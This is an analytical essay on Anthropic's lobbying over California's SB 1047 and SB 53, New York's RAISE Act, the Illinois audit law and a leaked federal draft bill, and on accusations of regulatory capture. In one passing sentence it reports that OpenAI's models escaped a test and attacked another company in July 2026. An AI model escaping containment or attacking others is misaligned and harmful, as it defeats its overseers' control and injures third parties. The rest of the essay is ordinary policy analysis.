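Amodei says Anthropic always saw SB 53 as a beginning. In a December 2026 post on X, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) translates in full into Chinese, he wrote that Anthropic had earlier drafted something stronger. He said that draft was one of the sources for SB 53, but that the bill's author had to compromise until at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. He may mean an unpublished text, because the proposal Anthropic published in July 2025 was weaker on incident reports and whistleblowers than the final law.

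The negotiations over SB 53 were private, so this account is easier to test against what Anthropic did next. If Anthropic accepted a modest law for tactical reasons, we would expect it to have backed stronger ones once it could.

### New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. That version banned the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic complained that key definitions were too broad or unclear, and that a company might not get a chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state acted. Some safety advocates accused Anthropic of misrepresenting the bill.

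Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it on the model of SB 53, and Anthropic then supported it. The agreed version dropped the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation, the same as in California, and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it does not require outside audits. But developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and large developers will pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee compliance.

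This looks partly like a repeat of SB 1047, since Anthropic criticised a bill with a ban and large penalties, then supported the resulting law, which had neither. However, it also accepted a 72-hour deadline and a dedicated state office, both of which it had asked California in July 2024 to remove.

Illinois went further than either state by requiring third-party safety audits. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill, SB 315, before the legislature passed it in May 2026 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Amodei wrote in his December post that Anthropic had played a key role in what he called the strongest such law in the country. Audits were the main safeguard that legislators had cut from SB 53, so Anthropic's endorsement supports his claim that the company wanted stricter rules than California adopted. OpenAI's endorsement weakens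 this evidence a little, because it suggests that large developers did not find audits very threatening by then.

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology companies over the proposal. Amodei lists Massachusetts, Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana as states where Anthropic has promoted bills stronger than SB 53.

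### The June 2026 framework

In June 2026, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for Congress and the states. Quartz reported that Anthropic said it was "time to go beyond transparency" to binding regulation. The company now wanted compulsory testing and, in the words of The Next Web's headline, wanted "governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments."

Anthropic also wanted state laws to stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the framework Anthropic had proposed. A federal law could meet that condition and still be weaker than some state's rules on a particular point.

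### The federal draft

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft was last edited on 29 September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. It would cover developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53 does, but would set the computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's.

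Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describe how the government could block a model:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and assess a developer's models and practices. They need no licence and can certify themselves. The developer can pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
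2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk must tell Commerce within 72 hours.
3. Commerce can then petition a federal court. It must show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
4. The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. If it agrees with Commerce, it can halt the model for 45 days.

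If an evaluator finds that a newly released model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the evaluator has three days to report it. Commerce must then build its own case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and persuade a judge that somebody may soon use the model this way. A serious flaw might not be enough if Commerce cannot show that the danger is imminent.

Under the draft, no other federal agency or official could suspend a model. Anthropic had its own reasons to want this limit. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, and the government had placed export controls on its Mythos and Fable models until it added safeguards. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the draft would have protected the company from similar actions less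 than critics assumed.

### Whether SB 53 would survive

Hashim reads the draft as overriding SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, since it would preempt state rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. SB 53's whistleblower protections might remain, because Cimino said the draft left whistleblower law to the states, along with child protection and common-law liability.

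Developers would have similar duties under federal law. According to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), they would have to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 15 days. California would mainly lose the power to strengthen its own rules. New York would also lose its 72-hour reporting deadline, and Illinois its audit requirement.

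Anthropic soon called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and said it would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino said that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He wanted to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. But he still thought that disclosure of testing and incident reporting should follow common federal rules. Those are the core of SB 53, so his revision would probably still have displaced it.

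In December, Amodei went further, admitting that the draft's preemption was too broad and saying that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. Under that approach, SB 53 would survive and California could add audits to it. But he was not sure that Anthropic would draft any more legislation, so the promised rewrite may never appear as a bill. He thought it might be better to offer members of Congress an informal framework.

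### The objections and the replies

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Both would preempt state laws on frontier AI, but only the FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to meet standards and hold a licence. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan supported the earlier discussion draft because of the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos could do in cyberattacks.

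Charlie Bullock, also of the Institute, argued that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. SB 1047's audits had a similar weakness because developers would have chosen their own auditors. Banning fees that depend on an audit's result does little to fix this.

Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. He also thought the draft would probably make orders blocking a model harder to get, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risk. SB 53 created no such power, but it left California's ordinary law on injunctions in place.

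Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. He compared it to emergency powers over workplace safety and dangerous chemicals. Mowshowitz objected that those dangers are ordinary and that a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible. He wanted the government to block a model first and defend its decision in court soon afterwards.

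In December, Amodei defended the courts differently, arguing that agencies with arbitrary power over releases often develop no disciplined process and end up approving more, while those that must justify themselves to a judge tend to be more rigorous. This is plausible, and a fair warning against judging a law by how strict it sounds. But an agency that blocks a model and must defend the decision a week later also has to justify itself to a judge, so his argument supports judicial review more than it supports requiring that review before a model can be blocked.

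Cimino defended the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion by pointing out that they came from California law, though he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. SB 53 uses the figures mainly to define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose, whereas the draft would have made them part of what the government must prove before it can stop a model. 陈 observes that no publicly known AI safety incident has reached these thresholds. Officials might still be able to meet the test, since it concerns imminent rather than past harm, but they would have no precedent to show a judge.

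Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. He praised the draft's provisions on developers' security and on the risks of automated AI research and of models escaping containment.

### The draft and the two California letters

| Subject | Anthropic's July 2024 request | SB 53 | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations, which officials may only raise | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
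| Outside checks | Annual audits from 2028, already in the bill | None | Evaluators without licences |
| Action against a dangerous model | Only if a catastrophic risk is imminent | No new power | Court order if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 15 days |
| Who can make the rules stricter | The legislature | The legislature | Congress |

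The power to block a model goes beyond SB 53, but in July 2024 Anthropic was willing to let California act against imminent, catastrophic risks, and SB 1047 already allowed courts to order a shutdown in such cases. The draft revived that position two years later, with a damage threshold twice SB 1047's $500 million. Its newer elements are a lower computing threshold and compulsory evaluations, which might give officials the evidence to block a model.

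The draft also addresses the main worry in Amodei's August 2024 letter, that officials could use auditors to enforce their own view of safety before any harm occurred. Commerce could not do this, because the draft gives it no authority to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. Bullock and other critics considered this lack of authority a defect.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it asked for regulators to have the authority to update the rules. The bill it circulated a year later fits badly with that request, because it withheld this authority from Commerce and preempted the states that might have acted instead. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that "can evolve in time".

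Amodei wrote that he had not read the draft, because it was a quick attempt to put the June framework into legal language for congressional offices that had asked. By contrast, he said he had spent hours a day for several weeks on SB 1047. He accepted responsibility for the mistakes and said Anthropic should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill. His not having read it makes the draft weaker evidence of what he personally wanted. It is still good evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to offer Congress, and Mowshowitz pointed out that people normally circulate a bill to show what they are asking for.

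### The two-to-three-year window

In August 2024, Amodei estimated that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years, or August 2026 at the earliest. Anthropic called for binding regulation in June 2026, two months before that. The estimate had not committed the company to anything, and it could easily have justified waiting longer, so the call is some evidence that it had not cited immature science only to put off regulation.

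The draft's contents match the prediction less well. Amodei's examples of prescriptive rules were aircraft and car regulations, which require a manufacturer to show that a design meets set standards before selling it. The draft would require outside evaluation, but a developer could release a model without it passing any particular test, unless Commerce proved in court that the model was dangerous.

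Even if the science is still not ready for detailed rules, as Anthropic could argue, the possibility that good standards are only a year away is a reason to let regulators add them later. The draft would have required a new act of Congress to add them, and in 2024 Amodei had doubted that Congress would act in time. Others also think detailed rules are premature. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

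His own proposals have since become more prescriptive. In a September 2026 essay, he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI laboratories. By December he also wanted waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement. The September essay came out a month before the leak, so the backlash cannot explain all of the change. Yet Anthropic left these ideas out of a bill it was still editing 17 days after the essay. Cimino said they were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy.

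Congress may not be interested in Amodei's proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that they had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

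## Did Anthropic seek rules that would burden its rivals?

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Clark (2025) wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that nobody can fully explain or predict what happens inside advanced AI systems, and called this "inherently very scary". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's worries.

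David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took his core claim to be that talk of AI safety is merely a commercial tactic.

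Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's responsibility. Wiener introduced SB 1047 more than five months before Anthropic wrote to legislators about it, and Anthropic never endorsed it. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and the Assembly privacy committee listed Anthropic as one of more than 50 supporters, along with trade unions, parents' groups and the University of California. Amodei later said that an Anthropic draft was one of the sources for SB 53, which gives Sacks's claim some support, but helping to shape one bill does not make Anthropic responsible for a national trend.

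In March 2026 Sacks said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", in which companies would need permission to release a model or sell advanced chips abroad. MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site that quotes him, reports that he also conceded that the motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors. If so, Anthropic might still be wrong about regulation, but it would not be pursuing regulatory capture.

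By August, David Sacks was again accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. His charge, as Kahn (2026) explains it in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, is that Anthropic frightens the government into adopting strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and that these rules then eliminate start-ups and open-source models. Sacks predicted that AI models would have to queue for a regulator's approval, as drivers queue for licenses at the DMV.

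### What investors and open-source advocates said in 2024

People made similar accusations about SB 1047 before Anthropic took a position on it, mostly against large AI companies in general. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), then a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and a "regressive tax on AI innovation". He expected large companies to use their lawyers and lobbyists to shape the bill's definitions, which start-ups and academics could not afford to do. The Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024) predicted "insurmountable barriers to entry". Fortune (2024) reported a more general worry that regulation would favour a few developers, and named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

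Open-source advocates were more concerned about the supply of free models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that without open-source AI "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die", according to The Nation (2024). Not all of them alleged a plot. In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024), who ran public policy at the open-model company Stability AI, wrote that a bill aimed at big technology companies might unintentionally suppress open models. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* blamed billionaires who fear human extinction, which would mean that the bill's backers were motivated by zeal rather than profit.

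Supporters often defended SB 1047 by pointing out that only a few major companies would have to comply. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, two Democrats in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, argued that this was itself a danger, because those companies could influence the regulatory process to protect their power.

### How Clark and Amodei replied

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Gizmodo reported that he also wrote to Sacks on X that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and on the importance of a federal standard.

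Amodei published a longer reply a week after Sacks's post. He wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic customers, and that damaging them "makes no sense for us". He also noted that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

The argument about customers is convincing for a start-up that builds, say, a legal research tool on top of Claude, because Anthropic would lose business if that start-up failed. It is less convincing for a start-up that trains a competing model, or for one that uses a free open model and would have to pay Anthropic or OpenAI if that model disappeared. Anthropic might gain business if the competitor struggled or the open model became unavailable.

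In August 2026 Amodei went further and said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, mainly through exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's capabilities. He thought that whether regulation leads to regulatory capture depends on its content.

### How a rule can hurt a competitor

A company can profit from a rule that binds it, as long as the rule costs its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed this kind of strategy in 1983, calling it "raising rivals' costs".

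Suppose a competitor sells AI services at $10 a unit, which just covers its costs, and Anthropic has to match that price. A new rule adds $1 a unit to Anthropic's costs and $3 to the competitor's. The competitor must now charge $13 to cover its costs. Anthropic can also charge $13 and, after paying its own extra $1, earn $2 more per unit than before, provided customers keep buying. If the rule added $1 to both companies' costs instead, the price would rise to $11 and Anthropic would gain nothing.

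So the fact that both California bills covered Anthropic does not refute Sacks. What matters is whether the rules would have cost others more.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in the same year how such rules find political support. His example was a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists campaign for on moral grounds and bootleggers quietly welcome because it closes the legal shops. Politicians can please both while talking only about morality. In the case of AI, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and a developer that profits from the rules would be the bootlegger, and Sacks is in effect accusing Anthropic of being both.

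In Yandle's account, a company could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still profit from rules against it. Evidence that Amodei believes his own warnings therefore counts only against the accusation of fear-mongering, which has also become harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked another company. Whether the accusation of regulatory capture holds depends on which rules Anthropic asked for.

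### Licences and regulators

In July 2024 Anthropic asked California to remove the only new regulator proposed in SB 1047, along with most of the power the bill would have given the state to act before harm occurred. A company that wanted to keep competitors out would probably ask for a licensing requirement, because developers without a licence could not sell their models. It might also want a powerful agency that it could hope to influence.

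Of the 17 requests compared earlier, only two clearly added to developers' burdens. One would have made developers publish their safety and security protocols, and the other would have made the quality of those protocols count in court after a catastrophe. Most of the others would have reduced the burden on every developer, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. This is strong evidence against the charge. But both additions would have been easiest for a company that already had a detailed, published plan, as one would expect if Sacks were right.

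Anthropic moved somewhat closer to Sacks's description in June 2026, when it proposed compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. The federal draft it circulated afterwards was still very unlike a DMV, which requires drivers to pass a test before they get a licence. Under the draft, a developer could release its model unless the Commerce Department persuaded a court to stop it. Even the evaluators would not need a licence. The waiting periods Amodei has since suggested for recursive self-improvement would be closer to a permission system, though they would mainly delay companies at the frontier.

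Sacks has a stronger case on chips. Amodei supports keeping American chips out of Chinese data centres, a policy that raises costs for Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic. He defends it on national security grounds and says Anthropic gives up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control. But neither California bill restricted chip exports.

### Who the thresholds caught

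Andreessen Horowitz complained that many start-ups had raised enough money to pass SB 1047's $100 million threshold. In a letter to Wiener, the firm also predicted that the thresholds would cover more companies each year (a16z, 2024). The computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year, and at least three models had already passed the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier.

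The first of these points is right, because a start-up that spent more than $100 million on training one model could have fallen under the bill. The second is weaker, because using more computing power would not have brought a start-up under the main test unless the cost also exceeded $100 million. Cheaper computing would therefore have taken small developers further from the threshold. If the price of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $25 million, a start-up could have used four times as much computing power without coming under the main test.

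Andreessen Horowitz had a better argument about fine-tuning, because the July text set no minimum cost for it. The August amendments added a minimum of $10 million, a figure Anthropic had requested. Andreessen Horowitz also feared that the Frontier Model Division would use its power over the thresholds to bring more start-ups under the bill. Anthropic wanted officials to be able to raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which would have addressed much of that concern. On both points, Anthropic asked for protections that start-up investors wanted.

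Midha thought even the $100 million figure was open to manipulation, since nobody knew whether it included salaries, data or earlier training runs. The version the legislature passed settled this by counting only the cost of computing power, at average cloud prices.

The table shows what each bill would have required from different developers.

| Developer | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
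| Start-up that builds products on another company's model | No developer duties, unless it fine-tunes a covered model on a very large scale | None |
| Developer that trains its own model with less than 10^26 operations | None | None |
| Developer above 10^26 operations that spends less than $100 million on training and has less than $500 million in revenue | None | Short transparency report, incident reports and whistleblower rules |
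| Developer above both of SB 1047's thresholds, with less than $500 million in revenue | All developer duties | Short transparency report, incident reports and whistleblower rules |
| Large developer that keeps its models closed | All developer duties | All developer duties |
| Large developer that releases its models openly | All developer duties, and some responsibility for modified copies | All developer duties |

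A start-up could write SB 53's short report in an afternoon. According to the Assembly privacy committee, the report consists of the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it.

In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations objected that SB 53's full rules left out small developers, the opposite of the investors' complaint. A company trying to burden its smaller competitors would want them included, but this objection came from opponents of the bill. They may have wanted a reason to reject the bill more than they wanted it to cover more developers, though they said they had taken the same view of SB 1047.

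The $100 million revenue threshold in Anthropic's July 2025 proposal counts against the company because it would have brought more medium-sized competitors under the full rules than the final law does. However, no public document shows Anthropic resisting the increase in the threshold.

### What compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what either bill would cost a developer. Estimates for other AI laws exist, but AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls them "notoriously unreliable". The nearest comparison is *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025), which used four language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. It estimated that each company would pay between $2 million and $6 million over ten years.

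AB 1018 would have required different work from SB 53, so these figures are only a rough guide to the cost of complying with SB 53. The higher figure comes to $600,000 a year, or 0.12 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that faces SB 53's full rules. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026. At that rate, $600,000 would be less than a thousandth of 1 percent of its revenue.

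The smaller company would therefore pay 130 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic. This fits Midha's phrase "regressive tax". Kahn, who supports regulation, accepts that larger companies probably find compliance easier. But he compares AI developers with restaurants, which follow many safety rules and still compete, with more than 3,000 in San Francisco alone.

But a cost of 0.12 percent is too small to drive anyone out of business. SB 53 would have to cost $5 million a year, more than eight times Rinehart's upper figure, to reach 1 percent of the smaller company's revenue. Smaller developers, which would have the most trouble paying such a sum, do not face the full rules.

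SB 1047 could have cost more, because it required outside audits and set larger penalties. It also had no revenue threshold, so a start-up that had raised a lot of money but sold nothing could have faced every duty. From the New World warned that the amended bill's fines could still bankrupt "any individual or small company". That is unlikely, because the penalties based on training costs began at 10 percent of the computing cost of a covered model, and an individual or small company would rarely have such a model. The fines also grew with a developer's spending, so they were less regressive than fixed fees.

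Liability is harder to compare because it weighs more on small companies when an accident is moderate, but not when it is extremely large. Suppose a company worth $20 billion and a start-up worth $200 million each face a 1 percent chance of causing an accident for which courts would hold them fully responsible. If the accident caused $200 billion of harm, neither could pay more than it has, so each would expect to lose 1 percent of its value on average, or $200 million for the larger company and $2 million for the start-up. If the accident caused $1 billion of harm, the larger company's expected loss would fall to $10 million, or 0.05 percent of its value, while the start-up's would remain at 1 percent.

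### The other large companies

If SB 1047 had favored large AI companies, they should have supported it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The blog post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* treats their opposition with some amusement, since many opponents had called the bill a Trojan horse for those same companies. Andreessen Horowitz's letter said that "nearly every major developer and investor" had pushed back, so the firm could hardly also argue that the bill favored large developers. Large companies sometimes misjudge their interests, but it would be odd for three of them to miss a benefit that seemed obvious to outside investors.

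This does not answer Sacks, because he accused only Anthropic. A rule might give one large company an advantage over the others, which would then have reason to oppose it. But Anthropic's own behaviour is hard to explain if it sought such an advantage. It asked for changes that made the bill cheaper for every developer and still would not endorse the result, as Mowshowitz (2025) pointed out in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast*. He also asked why a company would think it good business to antagonise the White House, as Anthropic did in 2025 by opposing the moratorium on state AI laws. A reputation for principle may help Anthropic recruit researchers, but that seems a small gain compared with the risk of a hostile administration.

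Lofgren and Eshoo were right that a law covering only a few companies encourages those companies to try to shape it, and Anthropic helped shape both bills. But in 2024 it used its influence mostly to ease requirements that would also have applied to its largest competitors.

### Where Anthropic could still gain

SB 53 could still have cost Anthropic less than some competitors, because it required practices that Anthropic already followed. A developer that published less would have to hire people and set up procedures that Anthropic already had. But in its letter of support, Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices, so any advantage would mainly have been over other developers. It was probably worth no more than the modest sums above.

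Anthropic was open about wanting SB 53 to restrain its competitors and create a "level playing field". This would raise the costs of companies that do less on safety until they match Anthropic's. A restaurant that already keeps its kitchen clean has the same reason to favour health inspections. Whether this is objectionable depends on whether published safety plans are worth requiring. It would be regulatory capture if the plans did little for safety and Anthropic wanted them mainly because other companies lacked them.

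The liability rule that Anthropic proposed in July 2024 gives Sacks a better argument, because it could have burdened companies that release their models openly more than those that don't. Suppose someone finds a way to phrase requests that gets past a model's safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, so it can add a new safeguard for all its customers and cut off anyone who misuses the model. Meta could not do either for copies of Llama that people had already downloaded. A court might therefore expect Meta to take more precautions before release, and Meta might decide not to release its best models.

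Anthropic could have profited if SB 1047 had limited open-weight models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* notes that many start-ups use open models because they cannot afford to train their own. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta founded, warned that the bill would increase "reliance on proprietary systems", and Anthropic's Claude is proprietary.

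Anthropic's request about fine-tuning would have had a similar effect on the most expensive open models. Under its proposed 10 percent test, a modified version of a $1 billion model would have counted as new only if the modification cost at least $100 million. If another company spent $60 million modifying such a model, the July text would probably have made that company responsible for the result, because $60 million would buy about twice the computing power needed for a modified model to count as new. Anthropic's version would have kept the original developer responsible. This would have protected the modifying company but made it riskier to release a very expensive model openly. Legislators left out the 10 percent test.

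There are two reasons to doubt that Anthropic was trying to hurt open developers. Part of the extra burden on them reflects an extra danger, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied. Anthropic also stopped asking for the liability rule after 2024, and SB 53 contains nothing like it. If Anthropic had wanted the rule in order to hurt Meta, it probably would not have given it up so easily.

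Legislators could also extend SB 53 later to companies it does not now cover. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the law's definitions to expand over time. Anthropic has encouraged some expansion. Its federal draft would have lowered the computing threshold to a tenth of California's but kept the $500 million revenue threshold, so the change would have added large companies with smaller models but not start-ups.

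Kyla Guru's suggestions to California legislators in August 2026 are more of a concern for competitors, especially testing capable open-weight models before release. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so a testing rule written only for open models would apply only to other companies. However, Guru was not announcing company policy, and the framework Anthropic published in June would have required testing of its own models too. A few days after the hearing, Amodei said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. He did not say how much those rules should burden the companies that release such models.

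## Did Anthropic weaken rules to protect itself, or hold a steady view of safety?

In July 2024 Anthropic asked California to take less power over companies like itself. It may have done so because that power would cost it money, or because it thought the power would make nobody safer. Both explanations fit most of what Anthropic did about SB 1047 and SB 53, so choosing between them requires evidence that fits one better than the other.

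### The case for self-protection

Legislators gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for in July 2024, including the limit on penalties, but it did not ask Newsom to sign SB 1047. A year later it endorsed SB 53, which lacked the liability rule Anthropic had called the core of its own proposal.

Critics also noticed that Anthropic's July letter had "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in its subject line, while its August letter to Newsom gave only the bill's number and author. Guides to lobbying in Sacramento advise writers to state their position in the subject line, and critics say the governor's staff use it to sort letters. If so, his office would not have filed the August letter as support. Anthropic knew the convention, so it probably left out its position on purpose. Clark's remark that the letter was not an endorsement also suggests this.

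This explanation could be true even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. Vox's *It’s practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically* argued during the fight over SB 1047 that Anthropic could not be the industry's "good guy" unless the government changed the incentives. Managers who fear a catastrophe still have to raise money, buy chips and release models before their competitors do. They may find arguments against a burdensome rule more convincing than they would if it applied to someone else.

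### The case for a steady view

Anthropic's defenders can attribute the same conduct to three beliefs: companies should publish their safety plans and tell the truth about them, the law should not lock in immature practices, and a bill is useful only if it can pass. On this view, Anthropic opposed the parts of SB 1047 that conflicted with these beliefs and backed SB 53 because it was consistent with them.

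Anthropic could also have protected itself more easily by taking no public position, as Google did on SB 53 while trade associations opposed the bill. Instead it proposed a liability rule that would have applied to itself, told Newsom that the amended SB 1047 was probably worth its costs while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and endorsed SB 53 when no other large developer would.

That is a good argument, but Anthropic was not in the same position as Google. Many of its employees joined because they worry about AI, and some might have left if it had opposed a safety bill outright. If Trazzi is right that Anthropic took a middle position on SB 1047 to satisfy both its staff and Amazon, mild support was the least damaging choice. Anthropic might therefore have acted much the same way whether its motive was self-interest or principle.

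The requests are often weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that a self-protective company had a 95 percent chance of asking California to drop the Frontier Model Division, and a company with honest doubts about state regulators had an 80 percent chance. Anthropic's request would then raise the odds of self-protection by a factor of only 95/80, or about 1.2. Much of the July list is similar, in that both kinds of company would have been likely to ask for the same things. Statements and actions that one kind of company would have avoided are stronger evidence.

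### What Amodei told the Senate in 2023

Amodei had described the rules he wanted a year before the letter on SB 1047. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), for a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, recommended a "testing and auditing regime" for new and more powerful models. Developers would test a model at regular points during training, to deal with any dangerous ability before training went too far. They would test it again before release. Amodei gave priority to biological, cyber and radiological risks, and suggested that tests could also measure whether a model could escape control.

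Amodei meant these tests to be compulsory. Seven companies had just promised the White House that they would do some testing voluntarily, and he said legislation could go further by requiring models to pass "according to certain standards before deployment". He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".

Amodei was equally direct when he spoke. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows that he wanted tests by third parties and by the government's national security experts. He described the aim as "prior restraint", meaning the government should stop a dangerous model before it does harm, and thought officials should be able to recall a model if the tests proved wrong. He also supported a duty to report failures and did not think it would hold back innovation. When Senator Josh Hawley asked what Congress should do first, Amodei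 again chose testing and auditing. He wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

SB 1047 was less strict than Amodei's proposal in one important respect. It let developers choose their own tests, whereas he had suggested making them meet outside standards. Yet in a July 2024 letter, Anthropic objected to the state judging the contents of a company's safety plan at all. It cited his testimony as evidence that dangerous models were coming, but did not mention the remedy he had proposed.

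Anthropic's main reason in 2024, that the science was immature, cannot fully explain the difference, because Amodei had already told the Senate that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy." He concluded then that the government should pay for research on measurement so that compulsory tests would work. A year later, Anthropic concluded that the state should mostly wait. Amodei also compared AI with cars and aircraft in both years, first to argue that AI models should have to pass safety tests, and then, in August 2024, to argue that prescriptive rules suit older industries.

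Anthropic may have had reasonable grounds for changing its mind. It published its RSP after the hearing and then found it hard to apply, so it had learned something about writing such rules. Amodei had also proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement, oversee the tests. He could trust NIST and doubt a new California office without contradicting himself. However, he had told the senators that he was "very agnostic" about whether to create a new agency, and Anthropic did not offer to support SB 1047 if a better-qualified body ran it.

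Some of his 2023 statements do support the steady view. He wanted a testing process with "some living element", because researchers would discover that tests they had trusted did not work. He compared this with regulating aircraft a few years after the invention of flight, when nobody knew much about why they crashed. He therefore did not invent the case for adaptable regulation to resist SB 1047 when he made it in August 2024. But in 2023 he wanted adaptable tests that a model had to pass, while in 2024 he wanted companies to decide what to test.

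The table shows what Anthropic wanted the law to do at each stage.

| Date | What a developer would have to do | What would make it take care |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Pass safety tests before release | It could not release a model that failed |
| July 2024 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Liability after a catastrophe |
| August 2024 | Publish a safety plan and be honest about it | Liability, insurance or private regulators |
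| Late 2024 | Publish a safety plan that others can verify | Any flexible incentive with enough support |
| September 2025 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Public scrutiny and penalties of up to $1 million |
| June 2026 | Undergo compulsory testing | The government could block a dangerous model |

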